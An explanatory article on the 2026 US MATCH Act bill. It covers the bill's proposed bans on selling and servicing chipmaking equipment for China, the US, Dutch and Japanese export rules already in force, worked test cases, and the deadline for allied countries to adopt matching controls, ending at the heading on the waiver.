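# The MATCH Act: the 2026 US bill on chipmaking equipment exports to China

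## Chipmaking machines and the export rules in force before the bill

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is a bill on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Members of the US House and Senate introduced it in April 2026 as H.R. 8170 and S. 4281. It would restrict the sale and servicing of such equipment. It would also extend US rules to machines from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries if their governments did not adopt matching controls by a deadline.

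The bill builds on export rules that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan wrote between 2022 and early 2026. All three countries classify machines by what they can do to a piece of silicon, in some cases down to fractions of a nanometre (a billionth of a metre), so understanding the rules requires some knowledge of how chips are made.

### From wafer to chip

A chip plant, or fab, makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in modern plants. It builds the chips in layers, repeating the same few steps dozens of times.

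A deposition machine lays a film of metal or insulator on the wafer, sometimes only a few atoms thick. A second machine, the track, coats the film with photoresist, a substance that changes chemically under light. In the next step, lithography, a scanner shines light through a patterned plate called a mask, and its lens shrinks the pattern onto the resist. The track then washes away part of the resist, leaving some of the film bare. An etching machine cuts into the bare film, usually with a plasma, which transfers the pattern from the resist into the chip. Other machines clean the wafer between steps, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or heat it briefly (annealing). Throughout the process, inspection tools detect defects, and metrology tools measure the size of features and check whether each layer is aligned with the one below.

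How fine a pattern a scanner can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. Regulators use a simple formula, which appears in a Dutch rule of January 2025, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) (the Staatscourant is the Dutch government gazette):

minimum feature size = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres. In a dry scanner, which has air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture reaches about 0.93 and the formula gives 52 nanometres. Immersion DUV scanners fill the gap with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the result to 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, so the formula gives about 10 nanometres even with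 an aperture of 0.33. The Dutch threshold is 45 nanometres, so it covers immersion DUV scanners but not dry ones.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV scanners, and none may go to China. Chinese plants that want finer patterns than an immersion scanner can print in one pass must use multipatterning, building up one dense pattern in several passes. In one version, the plant splits the pattern between two masks, prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the lines in between. In another, it deposits a film on the side walls of each printed line and etches the original line away, leaving two thin lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four.

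Multipatterning lets older scanners make advanced chips by using extra passes. Each extra pass adds deposition, etching and measurement, and another chance to misplace a line. Scanner makers therefore quote an overlay figure, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on an existing one, and regulators have written that figure into law. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it controlled tools that measure overlay because they are used in multipatterning. It also called carbon hard masks, a kind of deposited film, critical to the process.

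The method works at commercial scale. By 2023, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making chips for Huawei that were at least as advanced as the 7-nanometre class, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. ("7 nanometres" is the name of a chip generation and no longer the size of any part.) SMIC had no EUV scanners, but it did have foreign etching and deposition tools. It could not have made the chips with a scanner alone.

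### Who makes the machines

The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together hold 80 to 85 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. ASML holds about 83 percent of the lithography market, where its only real rivals are Nikon and Canon.

| Company | Home country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography: all EUV scanners and most immersion DUV scanners |
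| Nikon | Japan | Lithography, mostly for older generations of chip |
| Canon | Japan | Lithography, mostly for older generations of chip |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tracks for coating and developing; etching, deposition and cleaning |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most steps except lithography and tracks |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition and cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

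No country on the list makes every type of chipmaking machine. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, so a Chinese plant that loses access to an American etcher may find a Japanese one. Only ASML and Nikon make immersion scanners, and Nikon offers less choice.

Chip plants still need the equipment manufacturer after delivery. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to do preventive maintenance, recalibrate machines and replace parts. The excimer laser that provides a DUV scanner's light wears out, and the replacement normally comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. The optics come only from Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany. Chip plants run around the clock, so an idle machine costs money from the first hour. For the purposes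 of export rules, servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates and advice, whether on site or remote.

### How US export law reaches a machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). When a good is "subject to the EAR", the United States claims authority over where it goes, even when a foreign company ships it between two foreign countries. Most such goods need no licence. Whether a good needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used.

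Under a countrywide control, which combines the first two, BIS lists a type of machine and exporters need a licence to send it to any buyer in a given country, with stated exceptions. For the most advanced chipmaking tools, the control covers Macau and a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names companies and institutes that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, even with goods that other buyers in China can get without one. BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020 and YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, in December 2022.

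BIS also controls exports based on how they will be used. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its goods will help a Chinese plant make advanced-node chips, even if the plant's owner is not on the Entity List. This rule matters for CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers), which was making advanced chips but was not on the list when the Select Committee reported. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but if wafers can pass between connected buildings, it presumes that both make advanced chips unless the exporter shows otherwise.

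A licence requirement may still allow some exports, depending on how BIS reviews applications. BIS may review them case by case. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses them unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under a policy of denial, it refuses them outright.

BIS has two main ways to regulate a machine made by ASML, which is based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. The first is the de minimis rule, which gives BIS authority over a foreign product if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods bound for China. Under that threshold, a Dutch scanner whose only such content is an American laser worth 10 percent of its price falls outside the EAR. In October 2023, however, BIS set the threshold at zero for some older immersion scanners going to advanced Chinese plants, unless the exporting country controlled those scanners itself. Where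 the zero threshold applied, the laser alone meant that ASML had to apply for a US license.

The exception began to apply a year later, in September 2024, when the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for these machines. ASML (2024) announced that it would seek licences from the Dutch government instead of the US government to ship the two models concerned, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

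The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) goes further, since it can cover a machine with no American parts. BIS uses it to claim authority over certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or equipment. The FDPR is really several rules, each for a particular mix of product, destination and buyer. Since December 2024, two of them have covered chipmaking machines, including those that merely contain a chip from a production line with US tools. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip plants that exporters should presume any chip came from such a line. This presumption is formally a "red flag", which the exporter must resolve before shipping. Modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, so almost any of them can fall within these rules.

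### The US rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

BIS built its present controls in three rounds. The first, set out in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It required licences for powerful computing chips and a first set of tools essential for making advanced-node chips. It also introduced the rule that most affected servicing, which required "US persons" (US citizens, permanent residents and companies) to have a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China, even if the goods involved were outside the EAR. The same package extended the FDPR to foreign-made computing chips and supercomputer parts, but not yet to foreign chipmaking machines.

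In October 2023 BIS revised the equipment rules through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The revision added types of tool and extended the countrywide licence requirement from China and Macau to every country in the arms-embargo group, partly to make rerouting harder. It also introduced the zero threshold for older immersion scanners.

The December 2024 round of controls was the largest. *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List. BIS said in the rule that it acted because Chinese companies of concern had kept buying machines from outside the United States that were made using US technology or contained chips that depended on it.

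BIS responded with the two equipment FDPRs. One covers the most advanced tools going anywhere in China. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, but only when a deal involves a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, a label BIS gives to firms it links to advanced chip production.

In the same rule, BIS also moved seven kinds of equipment off the countrywide list and into a new category, 3B993. They included certain tools for etching, deposition, annealing and cleaning, as well as the less advanced immersion scanners. All of them can help make advanced chips, but BIS accepted that they have legitimate uses in ordinary production and so "do not warrant nationwide license requirements". An unlisted company with no advanced production could therefore still buy them without a US licence. Critics, including the Select Committee, point out that companies can move a machine from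 an unrestricted plant to a restricted one after delivery.

BIS also tightened its definition of an advanced-node chip, which many of the controls depend on. Logic chips (processors of all kinds) count as advanced at 16/14 nanometres or finer, and flash memory at 128 layers or more. For DRAM, BIS had used a line-spacing threshold of 18 nanometres, but makers could fit in more memory by stacking cells without crossing it. Since December 2024, a DRAM chip has counted as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The density test also covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors.

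BIS has not substantively updated the chip and equipment controls since then, according to ChinaTalk. It did extend Entity List restrictions in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but later suspended that rule.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands introduced its first national licence requirement on 1 September 2023, through Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). The regulation mainly targeted immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which in ASML's range means the NXT:2000i and its successors. It also covered some deposition tools, together with specially designed parts, software and technology. The ministry expected only 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that.

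A year later the government decided that older scanners could also help make advanced chips. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the requirement from 7 September 2024 to immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, which include the 1970i and 1980i. A third round took effect on 1 April 2025 and added inspection and measurement tools, more deposition and cleaning equipment, and software that optimises mask patterns. It also covered upgrades that raise a controlled scanner's output by at least 1 percent, much as BIS had done in December. In November 2025 the more precise immersion scanners moved to the European Union's common control list. The older class stayed on the Dutch national list, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows.

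On paper, the Dutch rules differ from the American ones in two ways. First, they are country-neutral, as the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) stressed, so exporters must apply for permission whether a machine is going to Taiwan or to China. Second, officials judge each application on its merits. *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), which announced an extension of the rules, insisted that this was "not an export ban". The published rules therefore show which machines need permission but not how often officials approve exports to Chinese buyers.

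Japan introduced its own controls at about the same time. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued new rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. These rules also apply to all destinations, as the think tank CSIS explains in its translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They cover 23 items, which IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* divides by process into eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection. The rules followed talks with Washington and The Hague, according to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023).

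From 28 May 2025, Japan controlled exports of more than ten additional semiconductor-related items, including some chip-testing equipment, annealing machines and tools that reduce lithography errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025). In October 2025, Japan revised its catch-all controls, which can require a licence for goods not on a control list.

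The Netherlands can restrict exports of chipmaking tools without the consent of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agree on common control lists by consensus. The 2023 Dutch regulation rests on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to control unlisted goods on grounds of public security or human rights. The ministry has used that power three times for chipmaking tools. Dutch law requires a security justification for each addition, which may slow the process. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can impose controls beyond Wassenaar's, but the Dutch texts do not support this claim about the Netherlands.

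### Where the three systems differed in early 2026

By early 2026 the three countries had fairly similar export rules for the most advanced machines, but their rules differed more on servicing and on ordinary equipment for restricted Chinese companies.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines used only for advanced chips | Licence for any buyer in China | Licence for listed types, to any destination outside the EU | Licence for listed types, to any destination |
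| Machines useful for both advanced and ordinary chips | Licence for restricted companies and advanced plants | Licence for listed types, including older immersion scanners | Licence for listed types |
| Other equipment for restricted Chinese companies | Licence for all goods subject to the EAR | No comparable general control | No comparable general control |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese plants | US persons need a licence | Licence for controlled parts, software and technology | No comparable general control |

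For older immersion scanners, the Dutch rule is formally broader than the US one. ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell them to any Chinese customer, while BIS requires a licence only for restricted companies and advanced plants. But ASML has kept selling these machines to other Chinese chipmakers with Dutch approval.

The American rule on servicing applies to people and companies. Engineers from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA need a licence to work on a machine in an advanced Chinese plant, no matter when the plant bought it. The Dutch government instead controls exports of specially designed parts, software and technology for servicing listed machines, as Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024). An ASML technician who already lives in China may therefore need no new permission to recalibrate a scanner with tools and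 knowledge already there.

ChinaTalk describes the gap more starkly, writing that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese plants even where they would no longer allow the sale. This seems right about the labour, but it leaves out the Dutch licences for parts, which could matter a good deal because scanners use up components quickly. It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the Dutch government applies these licence rules. Klever told parliament that a licence requirement did not mean the government would stop granting licences, and she declined to discuss her talks with Washington. Benson and Linafelter mention "often discreet steps" by the Dutch and Japanese governments to limit supply and service to advanced Chinese plants.

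The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have closed part of the gap with its December 2024 foreign direct product rules, but it exempted its main partners. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the 33 exempt countries: Japan, the Netherlands and every other EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, which all have some part in the equipment trade, are not on the list. It was unchanged in December 2025.

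The exemption depends on where a shipment starts as well as on who sends it. The new rules do not require a US licence when Tokyo Electron ships an advanced tool to China from Japan, but they can require one when a subsidiary ships the same tool from Malaysia.

BIS said it exempted the 33 countries on its list because their governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the authority to control the key machines themselves. The exemption does not depend on their using that authority, so Japan and the Netherlands keep it even if their controls are not equivalent to the US ones. Countries outside the list are exempt from the rule for the most advanced tools only if they adopt equivalent controls. The zero threshold for older immersion scanners is stricter than the list exemption, since it would apply to ASML again if the Dutch government took those machines off its own control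 list.

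## What the bill as introduced would ban

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced H.R. 8170 in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. They included John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Bill Huizenga, who chairs the subcommittee that oversees export controls. In a press release from Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), Moolenaar linked the bill to his committee's investigation of how China had bought chipmaking tools through gaps in the rules. More members signed on later, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), lists 28 cosponsors, 19 of them Republicans.

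Republican senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch announced a companion bill the same day with Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. They filed it as S. 4281 on 13 April. The two versions differ on which machines and plants the bans would cover, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. The House text, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), is the one that later went through committee.

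The bill would order the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Departments of Energy and Defense, to list the machines and plants concerned within 60 days and to publish regulations within 150 days. Those regulations, rather than the bill itself, would stop shipments through two bans. A countrywide ban would keep selected machines from nearly every buyer in China. A separate plant ban would keep almost all goods, not just chipmaking machines, from certain facilities. Both bans would also cover servicing.

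Exporters could still apply for licences, but officials would review applications under a policy of denial. That wording, from the introduced text, is stricter than the presumption of denial that Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes for the plant ban.

The bill applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The Secretary of State could add other countries that are under US arms embargoes. The House text would expire after five years, while the Senate text has no end date.

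### Which machines the countrywide ban would cover

The sponsors call their targets "chokepoint" tools, meaning equipment that China needs but cannot make itself. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) gives immersion DUV scanners as the main example. Under its general test for such tools, the bill covers a machine, or a component of one, if the agencies determine that no country of concern makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to those of the global market leader's product.

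Officials would apply the test as of the day the bill became law. If a Chinese company mastered a tool two years later, foreign versions of that tool would apparently stay under the ban.

The House text does not define "high volume" or "comparable". The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), defines both. A Chinese tool is comparable if makers of advanced chips outside the countries of concern would prefer it to the market leader's tool, or have no preference, considering cost, throughput, reliability and precision. The volume is sufficient if it meets 75 percent of current demand from the countries of concern.

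A tool is exempt only if it meets both conditions. If Chinese companies made an etcher as good as the market leader's, but only enough of them to meet 60 percent of that demand, foreign etchers of the same kind would remain banned. They would also remain banned if Chinese companies met 90 percent of demand with a machine that no chipmaker abroad would choose. An American or Japanese toolmaker could therefore lose a market in which Chinese rivals already make most of the sales.

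The bill sets a minimum list that applies whatever the agencies decide under this test. The list covers all equipment, materials and software that already need a licence for any buyer in a country of concern, plus four kinds of tool that the bill names. BIS described several of these four in its December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024).

| Tool | What it is for | When a sale to China needs a US licence now |
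|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | Printing the finest patterns possible without EUV | For any buyer if the overlay is 1.50 nanometres or better; otherwise for restricted companies and advanced plants |
| Through-silicon-via deposition and etching tools | Making the vertical connections through stacked chips, as in high-bandwidth memory | For any buyer if an etcher meets set limits on hole shape, speed and evenness |
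| Cryogenic etching tools | Cutting deep, narrow holes in a chilled wafer, above all for flash memory with many layers | For advanced plants |
| Cobalt deposition tools | Laying cobalt in a chip's finest wiring, for example as a lining under copper | For any buyer if the machine meets set process conditions |

The House text covers the four named tools "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would remove the 1.50-nanometre overlay threshold that now separates ASML's newer immersion scanners from the older 1970i and 1980i, so the ban would cover every immersion scanner.

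The same wording would affect the tools used to make through-silicon vias. To make one, a plant etches a deep hole into the silicon and fills it with metal, then removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the metal shows. BIS controls etchers that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 percent variation. It chose the ten-to-one ratio because it believed this would cover the vias in advanced packaging but not those in older processes. The bill would ban the tools for both.

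The bill would likewise cover any machine that deposits cobalt. One existing BIS entry covers machines only if they deposit cobalt or ruthenium and then copper, within stated ranges of pressure and temperature.

Last, the bill presumes that all equipment in three export classifications is covered, unless the agencies decide otherwise:

- 3B001 covers equipment for making chips. It includes etching, deposition, lithography and cleaning machines, and systems that pass wafers between chambers in a vacuum. It also includes some masks and the thin films (pellicles) that protect EUV masks, which are supplies for a scanner and not machines.
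- 3B002 covers certain test and inspection equipment, including tools that inspect EUV masks.
- 3B993 is the category that BIS created in December 2024 for tools with legitimate uses in ordinary production. One entry, according to Base's *ECCN 3B993*, covers certain machines that implant atoms in 300-millimetre wafers. The category also takes in specially designed components and accessories.

Listing 3B993 would change the most. Many tools in the other two classifications already need a licence for any Chinese buyer, so they are on the minimum list anyway. For 3B993 tools, the bill would replace a licence requirement for restricted companies and advanced plants with a countrywide ban, and BIS would have to justify each exception. The Senate text presumptively lists only 3B993, and leaving out the other two probably makes little difference.

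Dry DUV scanners are not among the named tools. They print too coarsely to meet the 45-nanometre threshold in 3B001, so whether the ban covered them would depend on the general test. If officials found that China did not make comparable scanners in high volume, the ban would also cover dry scanners, which do much of the lithography in older Chinese plants.

Summaries of the bill tend to leave out some of the items it lists. Baumgartner's office named only immersion lithography and cryogenic etching, but added "at a minimum". Tom's Hardware omitted those words and concluded that, after the sponsors dropped cryogenic etching from a later draft, only immersion lithography would still be banned countrywide. The introduced text also names through-silicon-via and cobalt tools, as well as the three classifications.

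### Which plants would lose nearly all supply

The plant ban applies to "covered facilities". A plant can be covered because of what it makes or whom it is connected to.

The bill covers every plant in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips, as defined in the Export Administration Regulations, except existing foreign-owned plants.

The bill also covers any plant that belongs to certain companies, even if it makes only older chips or no chips. The bill names Huawei and Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker. It adds three more companies by citing section 5949 of the defence policy act for 2023, which restricts federal purchases of certain Chinese chips. Mayer Brown (2022) lists them as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, together with any subsidiary, affiliate or successor. Huawei, SMIC and YMTC were already on the Entity List, where BIS can add or remove names and grant licences. The bill would write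 the restrictions on all five companies into law.

The bill also covers Chinese toolmakers. The clause applies to any producer or developer of chipmaking equipment that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country of concern. A non-binding opening section of the House text names ten toolmakers, including NAURA, AMEC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which builds lithography machines. Chinese toolmakers would have to build their machines without foreign parts, so the bill targets China's replacements for foreign tools as well as the foreign tools.

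This ban covers far more than chipmaking machines. It applies to every "applicable item", meaning any item that is or can be made subject to the EAR, which could include chemicals, measuring instruments and ordinary computers. The sponsors compare the result to the Entity List. For American goods, the bill requires only "comprehensive U.S. restrictions" on covered facilities in countries of concern, and it does not define the phrase. But the agencies would have to certify to Congress every year that they review all license applications for these exports under a policy of denial, which leaves them little room to write milder restrictions.

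The widest clause covers the facilities of any subsidiary, affiliate or successor of the companies above, so a subsidiary that SMIC set up next year would be covered from its first day. It also covers the facilities of any entity that has a joint venture, teaming agreement, joint research or development agreement, technology transfer or collaboration agreement, or "similar type of arrangement" with one of those companies. The clause seems aimed at front companies. Senator Ricketts complained that Beijing "easily bypasses" controls on named companies by using front companies.

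Read literally, however, the clause goes much further. A Chinese university with a Huawei research contract would own covered facilities, and officials would have to refuse it almost any item under US jurisdiction. This part of the definition also doesn't require a facility to be in China. The rule for American goods is limited to countries of concern, but the rules for foreign goods and for servicing apply to "any covered facility". That could include a European research institute that worked with a Chinese toolmaker, or a foreign equipment maker that developed a process jointly with SMIC. The sponsors seem unlikely to have wanted this, and their summaries mention only "subsidiaries and affiliates". The agencies would have to find a narrower reading when they wrote the regulations.

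The House text also covers any facility that "is or ever has been" under the ownership or control of a listed company, or "manufacturing at the direction of" one. If SMIC sold a plant to a German company, the plant would still be covered. A contract chipmaker's plant that once filled orders for Huawei might also be covered, depending on what "direction" means. The Senate text drops both phrases and covers facilities based only on their current ownership and operation. Its coverage of advanced-chip plants also depends on who owns or operates them rather than where they are.

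### What counts as servicing

Both versions of the bill use the same definition of servicing, which covers any servicing of equipment or components, in person or remotely. Its examples include work on the machine itself, such as installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, testing, diagnosis and software updates. They also include help for the people who run it, such as training, technical assistance, troubleshooting, process adjustments and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance".

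The list matters because equipment makers sell knowledge as well as labour. An engineer who phones a Chinese plant to suggest a different gas pressure is making a process adjustment. If the bill covered only repairs, a toolmaker could argue that the call was advice and so not banned.

The main US rule on servicing now applies only to US persons, whereas the bill defines servicing by the work done, regardless of who does it. The regulations would require a licence for all servicing of any applicable item at plants under the plant ban, and officials would refuse to grant one. This would apply to Dutch and Japanese companies if their governments had not imposed matching rules by the bill's deadline.

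The countrywide ban has its own restriction on servicing. Baumgartner's office mentions only sales when describing the ban, but the senators' announcement says "sale or servicing", which matches the bill's text. A Chinese company with no advanced production and no link to a listed company would therefore lose the maker's support for any immersion scanner it already owned. The bill has no exception for machines installed before enactment or for repairs that affect safety.

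### Four test cases

**A new immersion scanner for a Chinese plant that makes older chips.** Suppose the plant makes 28-nanometre chips, its Chinese owner is not on any US list, and it wants to buy an NXT:1980i. Today ASML can make the sale with a Dutch licence. Under the bill, officials would have to refuse, regardless of what the plant makes, because the scanner is on the minimum list whatever its overlay, the plant is in China, and the owner is Chinese.

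The sponsors want the ban to cover tools for both "advanced and legacy chips", as Baumgartner's office puts it. The reason, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, is that companies can later move the tools to advanced plants. But the ban would also affect companies that never intended to move their tools.

Suppose the laser wears out in an immersion scanner already at SMIC. All of SMIC's plants are covered facilities, whichever chips they make. If Cymer shipped a replacement from the United States, it would be exporting an applicable item to a covered facility, and BIS would refuse a licence. If Gigaphoton shipped one from Japan, the laser would still be an applicable item if it had any controlled US content or contained a chip presumed to come from a production line with American tools. Japan would then have to block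 the sale itself, or the United States would claim authority over it.

The bill covers all applicable items that go to a covered facility, whether or not the shipper also built the scanner. ChinaTalk calls the bill too vague to show whether laser suppliers could keep delivering once ASML could no longer work on the machine, but the text is clearer than that. ChinaTalk also worries that the administration would enforce only the bare minimum, which the bill's wording cannot settle.

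It is less clear whether the ban would cover parts already stored in China. Under current BIS rules, an in-country transfer means a change of end user or end use. If an exporter shipped a tool to a Chinese warehouse for a particular plant, moving it to that plant later does not count as a transfer and needs no new licence. If BIS treated spare parts the same way, SMIC could still receive lasers already stored in China for it, but ASML's engineers could not install them without a licence, because installation is servicing.

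The bill would prohibit a remote software update to a machine at SMIC on two grounds. It lists "updating software or firmware" as a form of servicing, and the software itself is an item that the supplier would be exporting to a covered facility. At an ordinary Chinese plant, whether the update was allowed would depend on the machine. The manufacturer could not update an immersion scanner, because the countrywide ban includes servicing. It could update a tool that China already made in high volume and to a comparable standard, provided the agencies had not listed that tool.

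A plant can also lose access to software it already has. Some programs work only with a licence key that the supplier renews periodically. BIS ruled in December 2024 that a key needs the same export authorisation as the software it unlocks, even if a listed company had access to that software before. The bill does not mention keys, but if BIS applied that rule to covered facilities, a supplier could not renew SMIC's keys, and some programs might stop working when their keys expired.

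**A tool for an existing Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC plant in China.** The bill exempts some foreign-owned plants from the countrywide ban. To qualify, a plant must already exist when the bill becomes law. The company that owns and operates it must still have its headquarters outside the countries of concern, and so must that company's ultimate parent. Ricketts' office describes the exempt plants as "U.S.- or allied-controlled", but the text does not require the owner to be from an allied country. TSMC would qualify as a Taiwanese company.

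The House text repeats the exemption where it defines covered facilities by the chips they make. Samsung's flash memory plant in Xi'an would otherwise be covered, since its chips have about 200 layers and the threshold for an advanced-node chip is 128. Because of the exemption, the bill would not prevent Samsung from buying even an immersion scanner for the plant.

But the exemption has gaps:

- It does not appear in the part of the definition that covers business partners. If Samsung had a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, the Xi'an plant could become a covered facility despite its Korean owner.
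- The countrywide exemption refers only to "exports" to foreign-owned plants, although the ban itself covers exports, re-exports, transfers and servicing. A strict reader could conclude that Samsung may buy the scanner but that ASML may not maintain it. The senators' summary suggests that they meant to exempt both.
- A plant must already exist. If BIS went on treating each building as a separate facility, a new building on the Xi'an site might not qualify.

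The exemption would apply only to the bill's own bans, so exporters would still need any permission that existing US rules require. Samsung and SK Hynix need yearly US approval to bring items such as American etching machines into their Chinese plants, according to *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026), a Korean report that relays Reuters. BIS said in 2025 that it would approve equipment to keep those plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

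Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their Chinese plants anyway. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant, which makes about 40 percent of its flash memory, to chips with 286 layers. Reuters' sources said the targets were 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix plans to move its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more. Samsung said its project complied with US rules and added no capacity, but Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had approved.

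The exemption depends on a plant's age and ownership, not on how advanced its chips are, so these upgrades would not end it. But in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, the Korean journalist 고 (2026) warned in December that the bill could make it harder for both companies to get equipment for expansion and for more advanced processes, and that much would depend on how Congress worded the exemption.

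## The 150-day deadline for allied countries

A US ban on chipmaking equipment would achieve little if Chinese plants could buy the same machines from the Netherlands or Japan. The bill therefore gives supplier countries 150 days to adopt matching controls. If a country does not, US officials must extend American rules to its machines. In the House text that the U.S. Congress published in April 2026, the 150 days begin on the day the bill becomes law, and officials must open talks with allied governments that same day.

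| Days after enactment | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| 60 | Send Congress a list of the machines and plants that the bans cover |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks, on possible incentives and on which countries have not yet matched |
| 150 | Publish the rules for American equipment; certify that every supplier country has matched, or list those that have not |
| 180 | Certify that all restricted exports and servicing need a US or allied licence, under a policy of denial |
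| 240 | Complete the day-150 steps, if they have used the waiver |

In practice, the allies would have less than 150 days to write their rules. They could start immediately on immersion scanners, which the bill names, but they would not know the full list of machines and plants until about day 60. The House text does not require officials to publish that list, so allied governments would depend on American negotiators to share it.

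The Dutch government has taken more than 150 days to respond to US pressure before. BIS pressed it on older immersion scanners in October 2023, and the Dutch licence requirement for those scanners took effect about eleven months later. The House committee later extended the bill's deadline from 150 to 240 days.

The deadline also applies to countries other than the Netherlands and Japan. An "allied supplier country" is any country that makes covered equipment and is not a country of concern, whether or not it is a US ally. Since covered equipment includes components, Germany could qualify through the optics that Zeiss makes for ASML. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 rules, described Germany as resisting alignment with US export controls. It also noted that South Korea and Singapore had not yet adopted matching controls.

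Under the House text, officials must certify that all supplier countries have matched US controls, so one country could block certification. The new US rules on shipments would then apply only to the countries that had not matched, but the rule on servicing would apply to all of them. If Japan matched and the Netherlands did not, Japanese engineers would still need a US licence to work at SMIC.

Day 150 is the deadline only for the certification or the list. The bill sets no date for the rules that extend US jurisdiction, but by day 180 officials must certify that every restricted export already needs a licence, which leaves them about 30 days to issue the rules.

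### The waiver

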